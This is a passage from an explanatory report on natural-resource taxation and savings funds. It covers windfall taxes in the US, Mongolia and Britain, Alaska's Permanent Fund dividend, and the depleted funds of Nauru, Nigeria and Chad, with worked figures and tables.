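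A state can cap the deduction for management fees or tax the payments as they leave the country. Zambia introduced a 15% withholding tax on services in 2008. A fee of 100 to a foreign affiliate saves the mine at least 30 in income tax but incurs 15 in withholding tax, which reduces the incentive to shift profits without removing it. Tax treaties can weaken withholding taxes because companies route payments through countries whose treaties set low rates.

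If these defences fail, Zambia can still collect the royalty, which at a 6% rate and a copper price of $8,000 a tonne brings in $480 a tonne. Mining's share of Zambia's tax revenue rose from 3.4% in 2000–07 to 11.6% in 2011, before the royalty doubled. Higher rates and better rules probably helped, but copper prices had also recovered, and the companies had agreed to pay arrears.

All of this requires auditors who understand mining, whom small tax offices struggle to train and keep. Zambia set up a specialist mining unit, and donors supported its pilot audits. In 2011, the IMF and the Norwegian Tax Administration began a joint programme with Zambia's tax authority. Sharing experts costs little compared with the revenue at stake. IGC's *Extractive windfalls and profit shifting risks*, a summary of Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler's study, suggests timing enforcement to the price cycle because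 companies shift more profit during booms.

The measured benefit of a strong administration is modest in mining. Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler found that when prices rise by 1%, mining revenue grows by 0.05 percentage points more in countries with strong administrations than in those with weak ones. For oil and gas, the difference is 0.26 points.

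## Windfall taxes in the United States, Mongolia and Britain

Zambia's 2008 windfall tax lasted about a year. The United States in 1980, Mongolia in 2006 and Britain in 2022 also imposed new taxes on oil or minerals after prices rose. Such taxes may make companies hesitate to invest again.

### The American tax of 1980

During the 1970s the US government capped the price of most domestic oil. In 1979 oil from fields that had started producing before 1973 sold for $5.86 a barrel, while uncapped oil sold for about $18.50. President Jimmy Carter wanted to lift the caps, but many members of Congress objected that oil companies would collect an enormous unearned gain. The compromise was to lift the caps and pass the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax.

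Despite its name, the tax did not depend on profit. The Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* describes it as an excise on the gap between the selling price and a base price that rose with inflation:

tax per barrel = rate × (selling price − base price)

Under the US windfall tax, major companies paid 70% of the difference between the selling price and a base price on most older oil. The rate on newly discovered oil eventually fell to 22.5%, because Congress expected higher prices to increase its supply. In 1980 the base price for older oil was $12.81 and the world price averaged $32.37, so a major company owed 70% of $19.56, or $13.69 a barrel. This took half the profit on oil that cost $5 a barrel to produce and 79% on oil that cost $15. The tax was capped at 90% of the profit on each barrel, which helped only the most expensive wells.

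Forecasters expected the price to keep climbing, some of them to $50 or $60 by 1985. Instead it fell.

| Fiscal year | Projected revenue, $ billion | Actual revenue, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 21.0 | 16.9 |
| 1983 | 35.1 | 15.7 |
| 1985 | 39.5 | 5.1 |
| 1987 | 52.5 | 0.0 |
| Total, 1980–1990 | 392.9 | 80.1 |

Inflation was also pushing up the base price, which narrowed the gap further, and domestic production was declining. Of the $80 billion collected, the government's net gain was about $38 billion. Companies deducted the tax from their taxable income, which reduced income tax revenue by about $37 billion, and some of the rest was tax on the government's own oil.

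The Congressional Research Service estimates that the US windfall tax reduced domestic oil output by between 1.2% and 8.0%, depending on how strongly supply responds to price, and raised dependence on imports by between 3% and 13%. American producers sold at the world price, so they could not pass the tax on to customers, and imported oil was exempt.

These estimates compare the tax with a free market. The 1987 paper *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax Act of 1980* also accounts for the price controls that the tax replaced, and this matters most for older oil. At the 1980 world price, a major company kept $18.68 a barrel after the tax, three times what it had received for its oldest oil under the controls. For oil that had never been under price controls, the tax lowered the producer's price.

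By 1988 the base price for older oil had reached $19.54, while the world price averaged $13.25, so the tax was raising almost nothing. Companies still had to comply with it, and the Internal Revenue Service had to administer it. Congress repealed it that August, citing these burdens and the reliance on imported oil. The US Department of Energy's *The Windfall Profit Tax* had argued that repeal would encourage investment and slow the fall in production, although the department belonged to an administration that already wanted repeal.

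Low revenue was a weak reason for repeal, because a tax on high prices should raise nothing when prices are low. Two years after the repeal, Iraq invaded Kuwait, the oil price doubled within months, and members of Congress proposed new windfall taxes. The old tax would still have been in force, since its phase-out was not due to begin until 1991. A bill considered in the 2021–22 Congress used the same design. It would have taken 50% of the gap between the current oil price and an average of earlier prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Crude Oil Windfall Profits Taxes*.

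### Mongolia and the unbuilt mine

Mongolia's parliament passed its windfall tax in May 2006. The tax took 68% of the part of the copper price above $2,600 a tonne and of the gold price above $500 an ounce. The government later raised the gold threshold to $650 and then $850. Copper smelted in Mongolia was exempt, because the government wanted companies to build smelters instead of exporting concentrate.

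With copper at $7,000 a tonne, Mongolia's tax came to $2,992 a tonne. A mine with costs of $3,000 a tonne would have paid three-quarters of its profit in tax, and one with costs of $4,500 would have made a loss. At $8,000, the tax was $3,672 a tonne, over three times Zambia's.

Gold was harder to tax because it is easy to hide. At a price of $700 an ounce, the tax under the original threshold was $136 an ounce, which a small producer could avoid by selling to a smuggler. Critics predicted that small miners would do this or under-report their output. With gold at $700, raising the threshold to $850 would have removed both the incentive to evade the tax and the revenue from it.

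The tax also disrupted plans for Oyu Tolgoi, a very large copper and gold deposit in the Gobi Desert. Its Canadian owner, Ivanhoe Mines, had not expected the tax, and the company's shares fell by more than 21% after the announcement. Ivanhoe objected that a smelter would add to the already high cost of opening the mine.

Ivanhoe and its partner Rio Tinto refused to sign an investment agreement unless the Mongolian government abolished its windfall tax. Parliament repealed the tax in August 2009, with effect from 2011, and the government accepted higher royalties from the Oyu Tolgoi mine instead. Commercial production began in 2013.

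Unlike the mining companies in Zambia, Ivanhoe and Rio Tinto could wait because they had not yet done most of their spending. They also had an interest in exaggerating the harm from the tax, so their refusal does not show that the mine needed complete repeal. It might have gone ahead with a lower rate or a higher threshold.

### Britain's Energy Profits Levy

In May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up oil and gas prices, the British government added a 25% Energy Profits Levy to the 40% tax that North Sea producers already paid. Unlike the American and Mongolian taxes, the levy applied to profits. Companies could deduct investment immediately, and an investment allowance let them deduct more than they had spent.

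| Start of rate | Levy rate | Total tax rate | Extra deduction per £100 invested | State's share of £100 invested | End date in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 25% | 65% | £80 | £85 | December 2025 |
| January 2023 | 35% | 75% | £29 | £85 | March 2028 |
| November 2024 | 38% | 78% | None | £78 | March 2030 |

The state's share in the table leaves out an older allowance, worth about £6 more per £100 invested, and special relief for spending that cuts emissions. In 2022 a company with enough profits to use all its tax relief paid only £15 of each £100 it invested but kept £35 of each £100 the field earned after running costs. Norway's 2020 relief had the same flaw. By late 2024 both figures were £22, as under a neutral tax, but unlike Norway, Britain does not refund explorers' losses in cash.

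A temporary levy with immediate deductions should speed up investment. A company that spent £100 in 2023 on a field due to start producing after the levy ended would get £85 of tax relief and later pay tax at only 40%. But the incentive works only if companies trust the end date, and governments kept postponing it. According to Full Fact's *The Conservatives* (2026), a Conservative government extended the levy to 2028 and announced a further year, but apparently did not enact it before losing the 2024 election. Labour then extended the levy to 2030.

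The levy can end early only if average oil and gas prices both stay below set thresholds for six months. According to the consultancy Westwood Energy, the thresholds for 2025–26 were $74.21 a barrel for oil and 57p a therm for gas. The official oil forecast for that year was $68.79, so companies could be paying a windfall tax on oil even with its price below the threshold.

Revenue has fallen from its early peak. In March 2023 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, expected North Sea receipts to come close to a record in cash terms. The OBR's *Oil and gas revenues* (2025) forecast £2.7 billion for 2025–26 from the levy and all other petroleum taxes combined.

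Mergers are reducing receipts further. A company with past losses but no profits cannot use those losses to reduce its tax, so it is worth more to a profitable buyer that can. Money.pl's *Wielka Brytania ma problem* (2026) reports an OBR warning that North Sea mergers will cost the government at least £1.3 billion. Part of this loss is a delay, since the OBR expects mergers to lower receipts until 2028–29 and then raise them slightly for two years.

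The levy's effect on investment is harder to establish. Mainwaring (2026), in *UK offshore faces deeper consolidation*, reports that executives call it punitive and describe prices as "far from windfall", and that companies are merging to gain scale and cut costs. But the largest oil companies began to leave the North Sea long before the levy. Westwood Energy's *The evolving corporate landscape on the UKCS* finds that their share of reserves has fallen from 52% to 16% since 2014, and that ConocoPhillips and Chevron had dropped out of the six largest holders by 2020.

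Investors had other reasons for caution. Labour promised in 2024 to stop issuing new exploration licences, and it announced a bill to ban them in November 2026 (Mishra (2026), in *UK government to ban new North Sea oil and gas licences*). A court battle also delayed two large fields, Jackdaw and Rosebank, for several years. The government approved Jackdaw in October 2026, and the OBR's latest forecast includes revenue from Rosebank and from future discoveries under existing licences (Lyon (2026), in *Healey's Budget prices in wave of fresh North Sea drilling*). A decline in drilling would therefore be weak evidence of the levy's effect, and the forecast assumes that some companies will keep investing despite the levy.

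### The permanent successor

In October 2026 the levy was still due to run until March 2030, and an early end looks unlikely. War in the Middle East has pushed prices up again, and the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) forecasts that gas will settle at around 70p a therm from mid-2028, probably still above the threshold.

A permanent Oil and Gas Revenue Levy will start the day after the current levy ends. The government published draft legislation in July 2026 and plans to include it in that year's Finance Bill. The UK government's *Oil and Gas* (2026) sets the charge at 35% of revenue above $90 a barrel for oil or 90p a therm for gas:

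levy = 35% × (revenue − threshold price × quantity sold)

Companies will calculate the levy monthly, and the thresholds will rise with inflation. The levy counts gains and losses on hedges, so a company that has fixed its price at $80 will owe nothing even if the market reaches $110. This avoids the problem that Norwegian salmon farmers faced. If a company sells to an affiliate, the tax office will use the market price.

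The new levy resembles the American tax of 1980, but it starts at a much higher price and has a lower rate than the one applied to most older American oil. Assuming that companies cannot deduct the levy from their other taxes, the total tax on a barrel that costs $30 to produce would be as follows.

| Oil price | Profit per barrel | Tax now, at 78% | Tax under the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $40 | $31.20 | $16.00 |
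| $95 | $65 | $50.70 | $27.75 |
| $120 | $90 | $70.20 | $46.50 |

Under the current rules, the state's share of profit is 78% at every price. Under their successor, it would rise from 40% at $70 to 52% at $120. But the new levy is charged on revenue, with no deduction for costs. If a barrel cost $100 to produce and sold for $120, tax would take $18.50 of the $20 profit. The government chose this design because it wanted a simple, predictable rule that applied only when prices were unusually high.

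### Promises made before investment

All three countries faced a problem that economists call time inconsistency. A state gains by promising low taxes before a company invests and raising them afterwards. Companies know this, so they demand a higher return or decide not to invest.

Suppose a mine costs 100 and brings in 150 a year later, and the investor requires a 10% return. The state promises a 40% tax on rent, which would take 16 and leave 134. Once the mine exists, the state could take 60 instead. The investor would lose money, with only 90 left, but would still keep the mine open. An investor who sees a 60% chance of this can expect only 107.6, less than the 110 required, and will not build, so the state will collect nothing.

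Less profitable projects are far more sensitive to distrust. If the mine brings in only 120, the promised tax is 4, which leaves 116. An 11% chance that the state will take 60 instead is enough to stop the project.

Boadway and Keen show that when a government cannot commit to future royalties, companies still extract efficiently from the deposits they have but invest too little in finding and developing new ones.

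How far a government breaks a promise by imposing a windfall tax depends on what investors expected. American producers had drilled many of their older wells under price controls and had not counted on $32 oil, so much of the tax fell on income that had not influenced their decision to invest. British producers had invested at world prices, which they knew could rise or fall. If a state takes more from such investors in good years without taking less in bad ones, their average return falls below what they had planned for.

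Britain has also cut taxes in bad years. It raised the supplementary charge, a North Sea tax, from 20% to 32% in 2011, when oil was expensive, and cut it in stages to 10% by 2016, after prices had collapsed. Taxes roughly followed the oil price, but investors had to guess when each change would come and how large it would be.

One remedy is to write such a schedule into law before companies invest. If the law already sets a higher tax above $90 a barrel, a company can allow for it when deciding whether to drill, and the government can collect it without breaking a commitment. A schedule can also reduce the pressure for new taxes. Norway's tax on profits has had this effect, but Zambia's fixed rates did not.

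A windfall tax's rates can be tied to price, which is easier to check, or to profit, which is closer to rent. Governments designing a windfall tax on AI developers would have the same choice, but no benchmark like the world oil price.

Later governments can still change the schedule. Congress amended the 1980 tax in almost every tax law over the next eight years, although the main changes reduced what companies owed. The schedule also has to raise enough in a boom to satisfy voters. In October 2026, as prices surged, the European Union was examining a new windfall tax on oil and gas companies, according to Offshore Engineer's *EU Weighs New Tax on Oil and Gas Windfall Profits* (2026). Britain's new levy would have collected $1.75 a barrel at that year's forecast peak of $95, which might have been too little to prevent calls for another tax.

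## Alaska: oil taxes, the Permanent Fund and the dividend

Alaska, like Britain, has repeatedly rewritten its oil taxes, but it is better known for its Permanent Fund and dividend. Since 1977 the state has saved a share of its royalties in the fund, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. People who want the public to share in AI wealth often cite this arrangement as a model. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, calls the fund perhaps the best known of the American state funds. It held about $91 billion in mid-2026, and that autumn's dividend was $1,200 a person.

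### The 1976 amendment

Alaska owns the land at Prudhoe Bay, where companies discovered North America's largest oil field in 1968. The following year the state auctioned leases there for $900 million, seven times its annual budget. According to *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (Goldsmith, 2011), the state had spent all the money before production began and was in effect borrowing from the oil companies against future revenue. Many Alaskans concluded that legislators had wasted the money, and they wanted to prevent them from spending some of the coming royalties.

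Alaska's constitution does not allow the state to reserve tax revenue for a special purpose, so a permanent fund needed an amendment. Voters approved one in 1976 by 75,588 to 38,518, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, which manages the fund. The amendment requires at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties, lease rentals and auction payments to go to the fund. A later law set the share at 50% for newer leases.

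Taxes on oil production do not go into the fund. Cole recounts in *The Permanent Fund at 50* that the House of Representatives voted to save those too, but the Senate refused. Goldsmith estimates that the required deposit, a quarter of royalties, came to only about 10% of the state's petroleum revenue. Legislators could spend the rest, and they abolished the personal income tax and raised spending per person to twice the average elsewhere in the country. They also made occasional extra deposits, which totaled $7 billion by 2010, compared with $12 billion from required deposits of royalties.

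The constitution lets the state use the principal only for "income-producing investments", so spending it would take another vote of the people. But the fund's income (interest, dividends and profits on assets sold) goes into a separate earnings reserve, which a simple majority of the legislature can spend. In June 2026 the principal stood at $73.8 billion and the reserve at $18.1 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026).

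Legislators argued for four years over whether the fund should finance projects in Alaska or seek the best return. They chose to seek the best return, and the fund, like Norway's, adopted a policy of not investing at home. Alaska set up other agencies to promote development, but Goldsmith judges that they had only limited success.

### The dividend formula

Governor Jay Hammond, a former commercial fisherman, had seen most of the gains from Alaska's fish go to people living elsewhere. In 1980 he proposed sharing the fund's income among residents, with larger payments to those who had lived in the state longer. The US Supreme Court ruled that this treated people unequally. The legislature had already prepared a replacement that paid the same amount to every adult and child who had lived in Alaska for a year and intended to stay. The first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000.

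The original formula, which is still in state law, is roughly:

dividend = (½ × average yearly realized earnings over five years) / number of recipients

The Permanent Fund's realized earnings exclude gains on assets it has not sold. If these earnings average $3 billion a year, half goes to dividends, and 600,000 people qualify, each person receives $2,500. Because the dividend is based on the fund's earnings, it depends mainly on financial markets and hardly at all on how much oil Alaska produces that year.

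### Effects on work and poverty

Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, used official survey data from 1977 to 2014 to test the common objection that such payments lead people to work less. Almost everyone in Alaska receives the dividend, so they could not compare recipients with other Alaskans. They compared Alaska after the dividends began with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of Utah, Wyoming, Washington and other states that matched Alaska's employment, industries and population before 1982.

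The share of people with jobs was only 0.1 percentage points higher in the real Alaska (95% confidence interval: −3.0 to 3.3). The share working part-time was 1.8 points higher (0.4 to 3.2), an increase of 17%. To see how easily chance could produce such gaps, Jones and Marinescu ran the same comparison 1,836 times with other states and starting years. About 94% of these runs gave a larger employment gap than Alaska's, but only 2% gave as large a gap in part-time work. The rise in part-time work was concentrated among married women.

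Jones and Marinescu think two effects offset each other. Research on lottery winners implies that the extra income alone would have lowered employment by about 1.7 percentage points, while research on local spending implies that recipients' purchases would have raised it by about 1.0. The implied net fall of 0.7 points is well within their confidence interval, so the study rules out a very large loss of jobs but not a modest one. Alaska also abolished its income tax and increased public spending just before the dividend began, and a comparison between states cannot fully separate the effects of those changes from the dividend's. An average family received about $3,900 a year, so the result is also weak evidence about payments large enough to live on.

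The dividend's effect on poverty is clearer. Official surveys miss much of the dividend because they do not collect the income of children under 15, and many adults forget to report their own payments. Berman (2024), in *A rising tide that lifts all boats*, added the children's missing payments to census records from 1990 onwards and calculated poverty with and without the dividend. The dividend reduced the number of Alaskans below the US poverty line by 20% to 40%. Among rural Indigenous Alaskans, it lowered the poverty rate from 28% to less than 22%. Without it, up to 15% of children would have been poor instead of 10%.

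These estimates cover direct effects and assume that people's other income would have been the same without the dividend. Goldsmith notes that the dividend may attract people to Alaska and so push wages down, which would pass part of the benefit to employers. Berman also finds that the effect has weakened since 2000, because dividends have not kept up with inflation.

### The production tax, 2006 to 2014

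The constitution fixed the fund's share of oil revenue, while the legislature fought over the much larger share that came from taxes. Until 2006, Alaska taxed the gross value of oil, with reductions for smaller and less productive fields. That August, the legislature replaced this with a 22.5% tax on net value, meaning the oil's value at the field minus the company's costs. The rate rose when net value passed $40 a barrel.

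Weeks later, FBI agents searched several legislators' offices. The chief executive and a vice president of VECO, an oil services company, pleaded guilty in 2007 to bribing legislators. VECO and the oil producers had favoured a tax rate of 20%. Juries convicted two former members of the House, Pete Kott and Vic Kohring, that year. An appeals court threw out both convictions in 2011 because prosecutors had withheld evidence, and the two men then pleaded guilty to bribery. The scandal did not involve the Permanent Fund, which, as Goldsmith points out, has no role in setting or collecting taxes.

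Governor Sarah Palin called the legislature back in late 2007 to replace the tainted law. The new tax started at 25% of net value. For each dollar of net value above $30 a barrel, the rate on the whole amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, and more slowly once it reached 50%. At a net value of $80, the rate was 45%. The state would have taken about 77 cents of the next dollar, 45 cents in tax on that dollar and 32 cents from the 0.4-point increase in the rate on the other $80. Companies argued that this left them too little of the gain from high prices to justify investing.

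In 2013 the legislature accepted that argument and set a flat rate of 35%. It also gave companies a credit for each barrel from older fields. The credit was worth up to $8 and shrank as the oil price rose. The table compares the three taxes on a barrel that costs $25 to produce from an older field. It leaves out investment credits, which reduced the tax companies owed under the first two taxes.

| Tax | Tax on a barrel worth $55 at the field | Tax on a barrel worth $105 at the field |
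|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $6.75 | $26.00 |
| 2007 | $7.50 | $36.00 |
| 2013 | $2.50 | $23.00 |

Opponents called the 2013 law a giveaway and forced a referendum on repeal in August 2014. Oil companies heavily outspent them, and voters kept the law by about 53% to 47%. Lawful campaigning thus secured the companies a much larger tax cut than the bribes were meant to secure. But some voters may have kept the law because they believed lower taxes would slow the long decline in production.

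Oil prices collapsed within months of the vote. Revenue would have fallen sharply under any of the three taxes, so the new law was not the main cause of the budget crisis that followed.

### How the fund joined the budget

By 2016 the state had a deficit of several billion dollars and neither an income tax nor a statewide sales tax. The legislature could not agree on a remedy, so Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend. The payment fell from more than $2,000 to $1,022, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*. Walker said the cut was necessary to ensure future dividends.

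A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law required the full payment. The Alaska Supreme Court (2017) ruled for Walker because the 1976 amendment had exempted deposits into the fund from the ban on reserving revenue, but not the fund's income. The dividend is therefore ordinary spending, which the legislature must approve each year and the governor can veto. Legislators have set the amount in budget negotiations ever since.

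| Year | Payment per person | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $331 | Formula |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Formula, reduced by veto |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Budget, including about $650 of energy relief |
| 2023 | $1,312 | Budget |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Budget, including energy relief |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Budget |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Budget, including $200 of energy relief |

After inflation, the 2025 dividend was the lowest ever, as Sabbatini reports in the Juneau Independent.

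In 2018 the legislature also began using the fund's earnings to pay for public services, under a rule that limits the yearly draw:

draw = 5% × average value of the fund over five earlier years

For the budget year that began in July 2026, the five values run from 2021 to 2025 and average $79.9 billion, which gives a draw of $4.0 billion. Averaging prevents a sudden fall in markets from causing an equally sudden cut in spending. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) puts the fund's contribution at more than 66% of the state's annual revenue. That figure must exclude federal money, since the whole budget was $12.8 billion.

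The draw rule does not divide the money between dividends and services, so legislators have to do so every spring. In April 2026 the House voted 21 to 19 for a budget with a $1,500 dividend and a one-time increase of nearly $158 million for public schools (Smith 2026, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*). The Alaska Legislative Finance Division estimated that a $1,500 dividend would cost $992 million and a $1,000 dividend $674 million. The $318 million difference is about twice the school increase. Negotiators settled on $1,000, plus $200 from the extra oil revenue that war with Iran had brought in.

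The dividend thus took about a sixth of the draw. In 2021 a legislative working group recommended that it take half, which would have meant about $3,000 a person in 2026. The old formula would pay even more. Figures in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment* (Keithley, 2026) imply that dividends under that formula would cost about $3.4 billion a year between 2028 and 2036, or about 70% of the draw.

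Reducing the dividend works like a tax of the same amount on every resident. A $1,000 cut equals 5% of income for someone who earns $20,000 and 0.5% for someone who earns $200,000. An income tax would put more of the burden on the rich and would also apply to people who work in Alaska but live elsewhere. Hammond wanted the state to pay out all of the fund's income and then persuade voters to return some of it in taxes, so they would see what public services cost.

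### Dividends as protection for the fund

Supporters of dividends often argue that yearly payments give voters a reason to defend a fund from politicians. Goldsmith largely agrees, and thinks Alaska's fund would have survived without a dividend but would be much smaller. Legislators made extra deposits partly to raise future dividends. In 1999 the governor asked voters whether the state could use earnings left over after paying dividends and protecting the fund from inflation. The legislature already had the legal power to use this money, but left it alone after 83% voted no.

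Alaska's other savings account, the Constitutional Budget Reserve, is a rough comparison for the Permanent Fund. The reserve pays no dividend, and the state spent most of it on deficits after 2014, while the Permanent Fund kept its principal. But the reserve existed to cover deficits, and the constitution protected the Permanent Fund's principal regardless of what voters thought. Norway's fund has grown without paying a dividend, under a spending rule that depends on agreement among the main parties.

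The record since 2016 is less favourable to the argument. Goldsmith wrote in 2011 that no legislator would propose a smaller dividend for fear of losing the next election, but five years later Governor Bill Walker halved it. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising full dividends, so voters probably punished the cut. Yet the legislature has not paid the full formula amount since the cut. The dividend's popularity was not enough to protect it once oil revenue could no longer pay for both the dividend and schools and other services.

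Popular support for the dividend also does little to protect the fund's long-term value. Inflation erodes the principal unless the legislature moves some earnings into it each year. The legislature skipped this transfer in the 2025 and 2026 budget years, leaving the money in the earnings reserve, where legislators can still spend it. The 2026 transfer would have been about $1.5 billion. Residents notice a smaller dividend at once but lose nothing immediately when the legislature skips a transfer. In 2024 and 2026, legislators used unexpected oil revenue for energy payments, although earlier legislatures had often put such windfalls in the fund.

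The same conflict has arisen over a proposed constitutional amendment. Governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins wants to change how the constitution protects the fund, and one proposal would merge the principal and the earnings reserve. The merger would prevent a budget crisis if the reserve ran out while the fund as a whole was still large. Keithley, who campaigns for the dividend, objects that it would also let the state draw on principal when earnings fall short. He would accept it if the constitution also guaranteed residents half of every draw and limited state spending.

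## Resource funds that were emptied: Nauru, Nigeria and Chad

Alaska's legislature cannot spend the Permanent Fund's principal unless voters approve. Nauru, Nigeria and Chad also set resource money aside, but with weaker protection, and lost or spent nearly all of it. Many economists see such failures as part of a "resource curse", in which countries rich in oil or minerals grow more slowly or become worse governed, though they disagree about how common it is.

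### Nauru's phosphate trust

Nauru, a small Pacific island, had one export, phosphate rock, and its government knew at independence in 1968 that the deposits would last only a generation or two. It saved part of the income in the Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust. *Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust*, an entry in Kris Yotam's wiki, puts mining income at A$100 million to A$120 million a year and government spending at about A$30 million, which left roughly A$80 million a year to save. The entry gives the trust's estimated value in 1991 as A$1.3 billion, while The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts its peak value at over A$1.7 billion.

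Even the lower figure, A$1.3 billion, might have been enough to replace the income from the mines. Under a 3% spending rule like Norway's, a fund of that size would pay out A$39 million a year indefinitely, more than the government had been spending. But the government could not have claimed the full payout, since parts of the trust were for landowners, housing and the repair of mined land.

Phosphate prices began to fall in about 1988. According to SPREP, the Pacific's regional environment body, Nauru's government failed to cut its spending to match and started drawing on the trust. The law firm Allens says in its own history that the trust's managers went looking for new investments after a few years of poor returns. The state bought cruise ships, aircraft and foreign hotels, and politicians chartered flights to go shopping abroad.

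The trust's best-known investment was a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci. More than 100 Nauruan dignitaries flew to Britain in June 1993, the month it opened (RNZ, 2025). The show could account for only a small part of the trust's losses, and corruption, years of overspending and debt did far more damage. By 2004 the trust was selling its main properties, including Nauru House in Melbourne and a hotel in Sydney, to pay creditors, according to Mooflife's *Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust financial collapse from Leonardo the Musical investment*. The following year creditors repossessed the national airline's only Boeing 737.

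Nauru set up a second fund in 2015, with foreign governments as co-trustees. Nauru's president chairs the committee that runs it, and Australia, New Zealand and Taiwan, which all contribute money, have seats. The Nauru Intergenerational Trust Fund's *Background* (2022) names an outside investment manager, Mercer, and an outside auditor. Nauru pays in a share of its revenue under an agreed formula. Payouts were due to begin after 2033 unless the committee chose an earlier date. The fund's latest self-assessment, IFSWF's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment*, gives the start date as 2035. Payouts must stay below the expected long-term return so that the principal survives.

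Nauru paid about 8.5% of GDP into the fund in the 2025 financial year, which turned a budget surplus of 3.6% of GDP into a deficit of 4.9% (IMF, 2025). Foreign grants came to 25.6% of GDP that year. A government that tried to seize the fund would put much of that aid at risk, which probably protects the money better than the committee's rules do. The main test of the arrangement will come when payouts begin, which is years away.

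### Nigeria's Excess Crude Account

Nigeria's budget assumes an oil price for the year. In 2004 President Olusegun Obasanjo's government created the Excess Crude Account to hold whatever oil brought in above that benchmark:

amount to save = (actual price − benchmark price) × quantity sold

BusinessDay reports that the account peaked at over $20 billion in 2008, although Leadership, another Nigerian newspaper, places the peak under Obasanjo, who left office in 2007. Later balances reported by both newspapers and 21st Century Chronicle show that little of the money remained.

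| Date | Balance |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Over $20 billion |
| 2015 | $2.47 billion |
| February 2021 | $72.4 million |
| March 2023 | $473,755 |
| August 2025 | $535,823 |

Much of what was left in 2021 disappeared in a single month. The balance fell from $35.37 million at the end of May 2022 to $376,655 at the end of June, and the accountant general gave no reason. (*Nigeria's Rainy Day Oil Revenue Plunges by 10,000%* reports the figures under an impossible headline; the fall was 99%.)

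The account had no firm legal basis, and in practice a withdrawal needed only a political deal between the president and the state governors. Section 162 of the constitution requires the federal government to pay its revenue into a common pool, the Federation Account, as The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria's federation account crisis and the case for reform (2)* explains. The federal, state and local governments divide this pool, so governors could argue that the savings already belonged partly to their states, and they repeatedly pressed for withdrawals to top up their monthly allocations. Federal governments also used the account to cover budget shortfalls, security operations and fuel subsidies.

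Neither side had much reason to leave money in the account. A governor who did so had no assurance that the president, the other governors or his own successor would do the same. Eze Onyekpere of the Centre for Social Justice, a Nigerian campaign group, told Leadership that it was "an orphaned fund" and that nobody was truly accountable for managing it.

In 2011 Nigeria passed a law creating a sovereign wealth fund, the Nigeria Sovereign Investment Authority. Unlike the Excess Crude Account, the authority has a statute and a board, and it divides its money between separate funds for stabilising the budget, for future generations and for infrastructure. But it started with only $1 billion, and the government kept the Excess Crude Account open. A statute can protect only the money a government has already saved. The newspaper Leadership found no known deposits in the Excess Crude Account between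 May 2023, when President Bola Tinubu took office, and late 2025, although the average oil price was above the $77.96-a-barrel benchmark in the 2024 budget.

The war in the Middle East has since produced another windfall. Nigeria's 2026 budget assumed $65 a barrel, but oil had reached about $120 before Tinubu signed the budget in April. National Daily complained that the country was still borrowing heavily and wondered whether the account still existed.

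### Chad's bargain with the World Bank

Chad did have a law, with a foreign lender to enforce it. In the 1990s a group of oil companies led by Exxon wanted to develop fields in southern Chad and build a pipeline through Cameroon to the sea. Chad was among the world's poorest countries and had a long history of civil war. The companies and their banks would not go ahead without an international development agency. Their requirement gave the World Bank unusual influence over the project, though it supplied only about 9% of the planned finance.

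The Bank used that influence to obtain a law on oil revenue. Parliament passed it on 30 December 1998, according to the World Bank's *Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development and Pipeline Project*, though it is usually known as the 1999 law. Of every $100 in royalties, $10 went to a Future Generations Fund, $72 to priorities such as health, education and roads, $4.50 to the oil-producing region and $13.50 to the general budget. The companies paid the money into an escrow account in London, and a committee that included four civil society representatives had to approve spending on the priorities.

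Chad's oil began to flow in 2003, ahead of schedule. The World Bank had assumed a price of about $15 a barrel, but the average from 2004 to 2007 was $65. According to the Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009), Chad's government received almost $4.4 billion from oil between 2003 and 2008, 17 times the forecast.

In 2005 Chad's government asked the World Bank to relax the oil revenue law, and the Bank refused. Chad amended the law anyway on 29 December, abolishing the Future Generations Fund, releasing its $36 million to cover the deficit, and adding security to the list of priority sectors. A week later the Bank suspended its lending and froze the escrow account. In a new agreement in July 2006, Chad promised to spend 70% of its whole budget on priority sectors, not counting security. Campaign groups objected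 that this did not repair the damage to the original law, GlobalCapital reported. In 2007 the priority sectors received about 58% of the budget, mainly because military spending had risen sharply.

The Bank then asked for its money back. Chad repaid $65.7 million in September 2008, less than two weeks of that year's oil revenue.

By then the Bank had little leverage. Its influence had been greatest before construction, when the companies would not build without it. Afterward it could only withhold loans, and oil brought in far more than all foreign aid combined. Governments exploit the same weakness when they impose windfall taxes on an investor who has already built a mine. The escrow account was weak too, and one person involved told the evaluators that the "lockbox turned out to be made of tissue paper". It depended on the oil companies, which had billions of dollars tied up in Chad. At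 the government's request, they stopped paying into it for a time, and the Bank granted them a waiver.

The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group concluded that no alternative design would have met the programme's aims without a committed government. Chad's government blamed the security situation, and rebels did attack the capital in 2006 and 2008. The evaluators also found faults in the law itself. It set spending targets but put little emphasis on results, so Chad built facilities without the money to run them. Still, they thought that priority sectors had probably received more than they would have without the Bank, and that the companies would have built the pipeline anyway within a year or two.

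### Resource exports and growth

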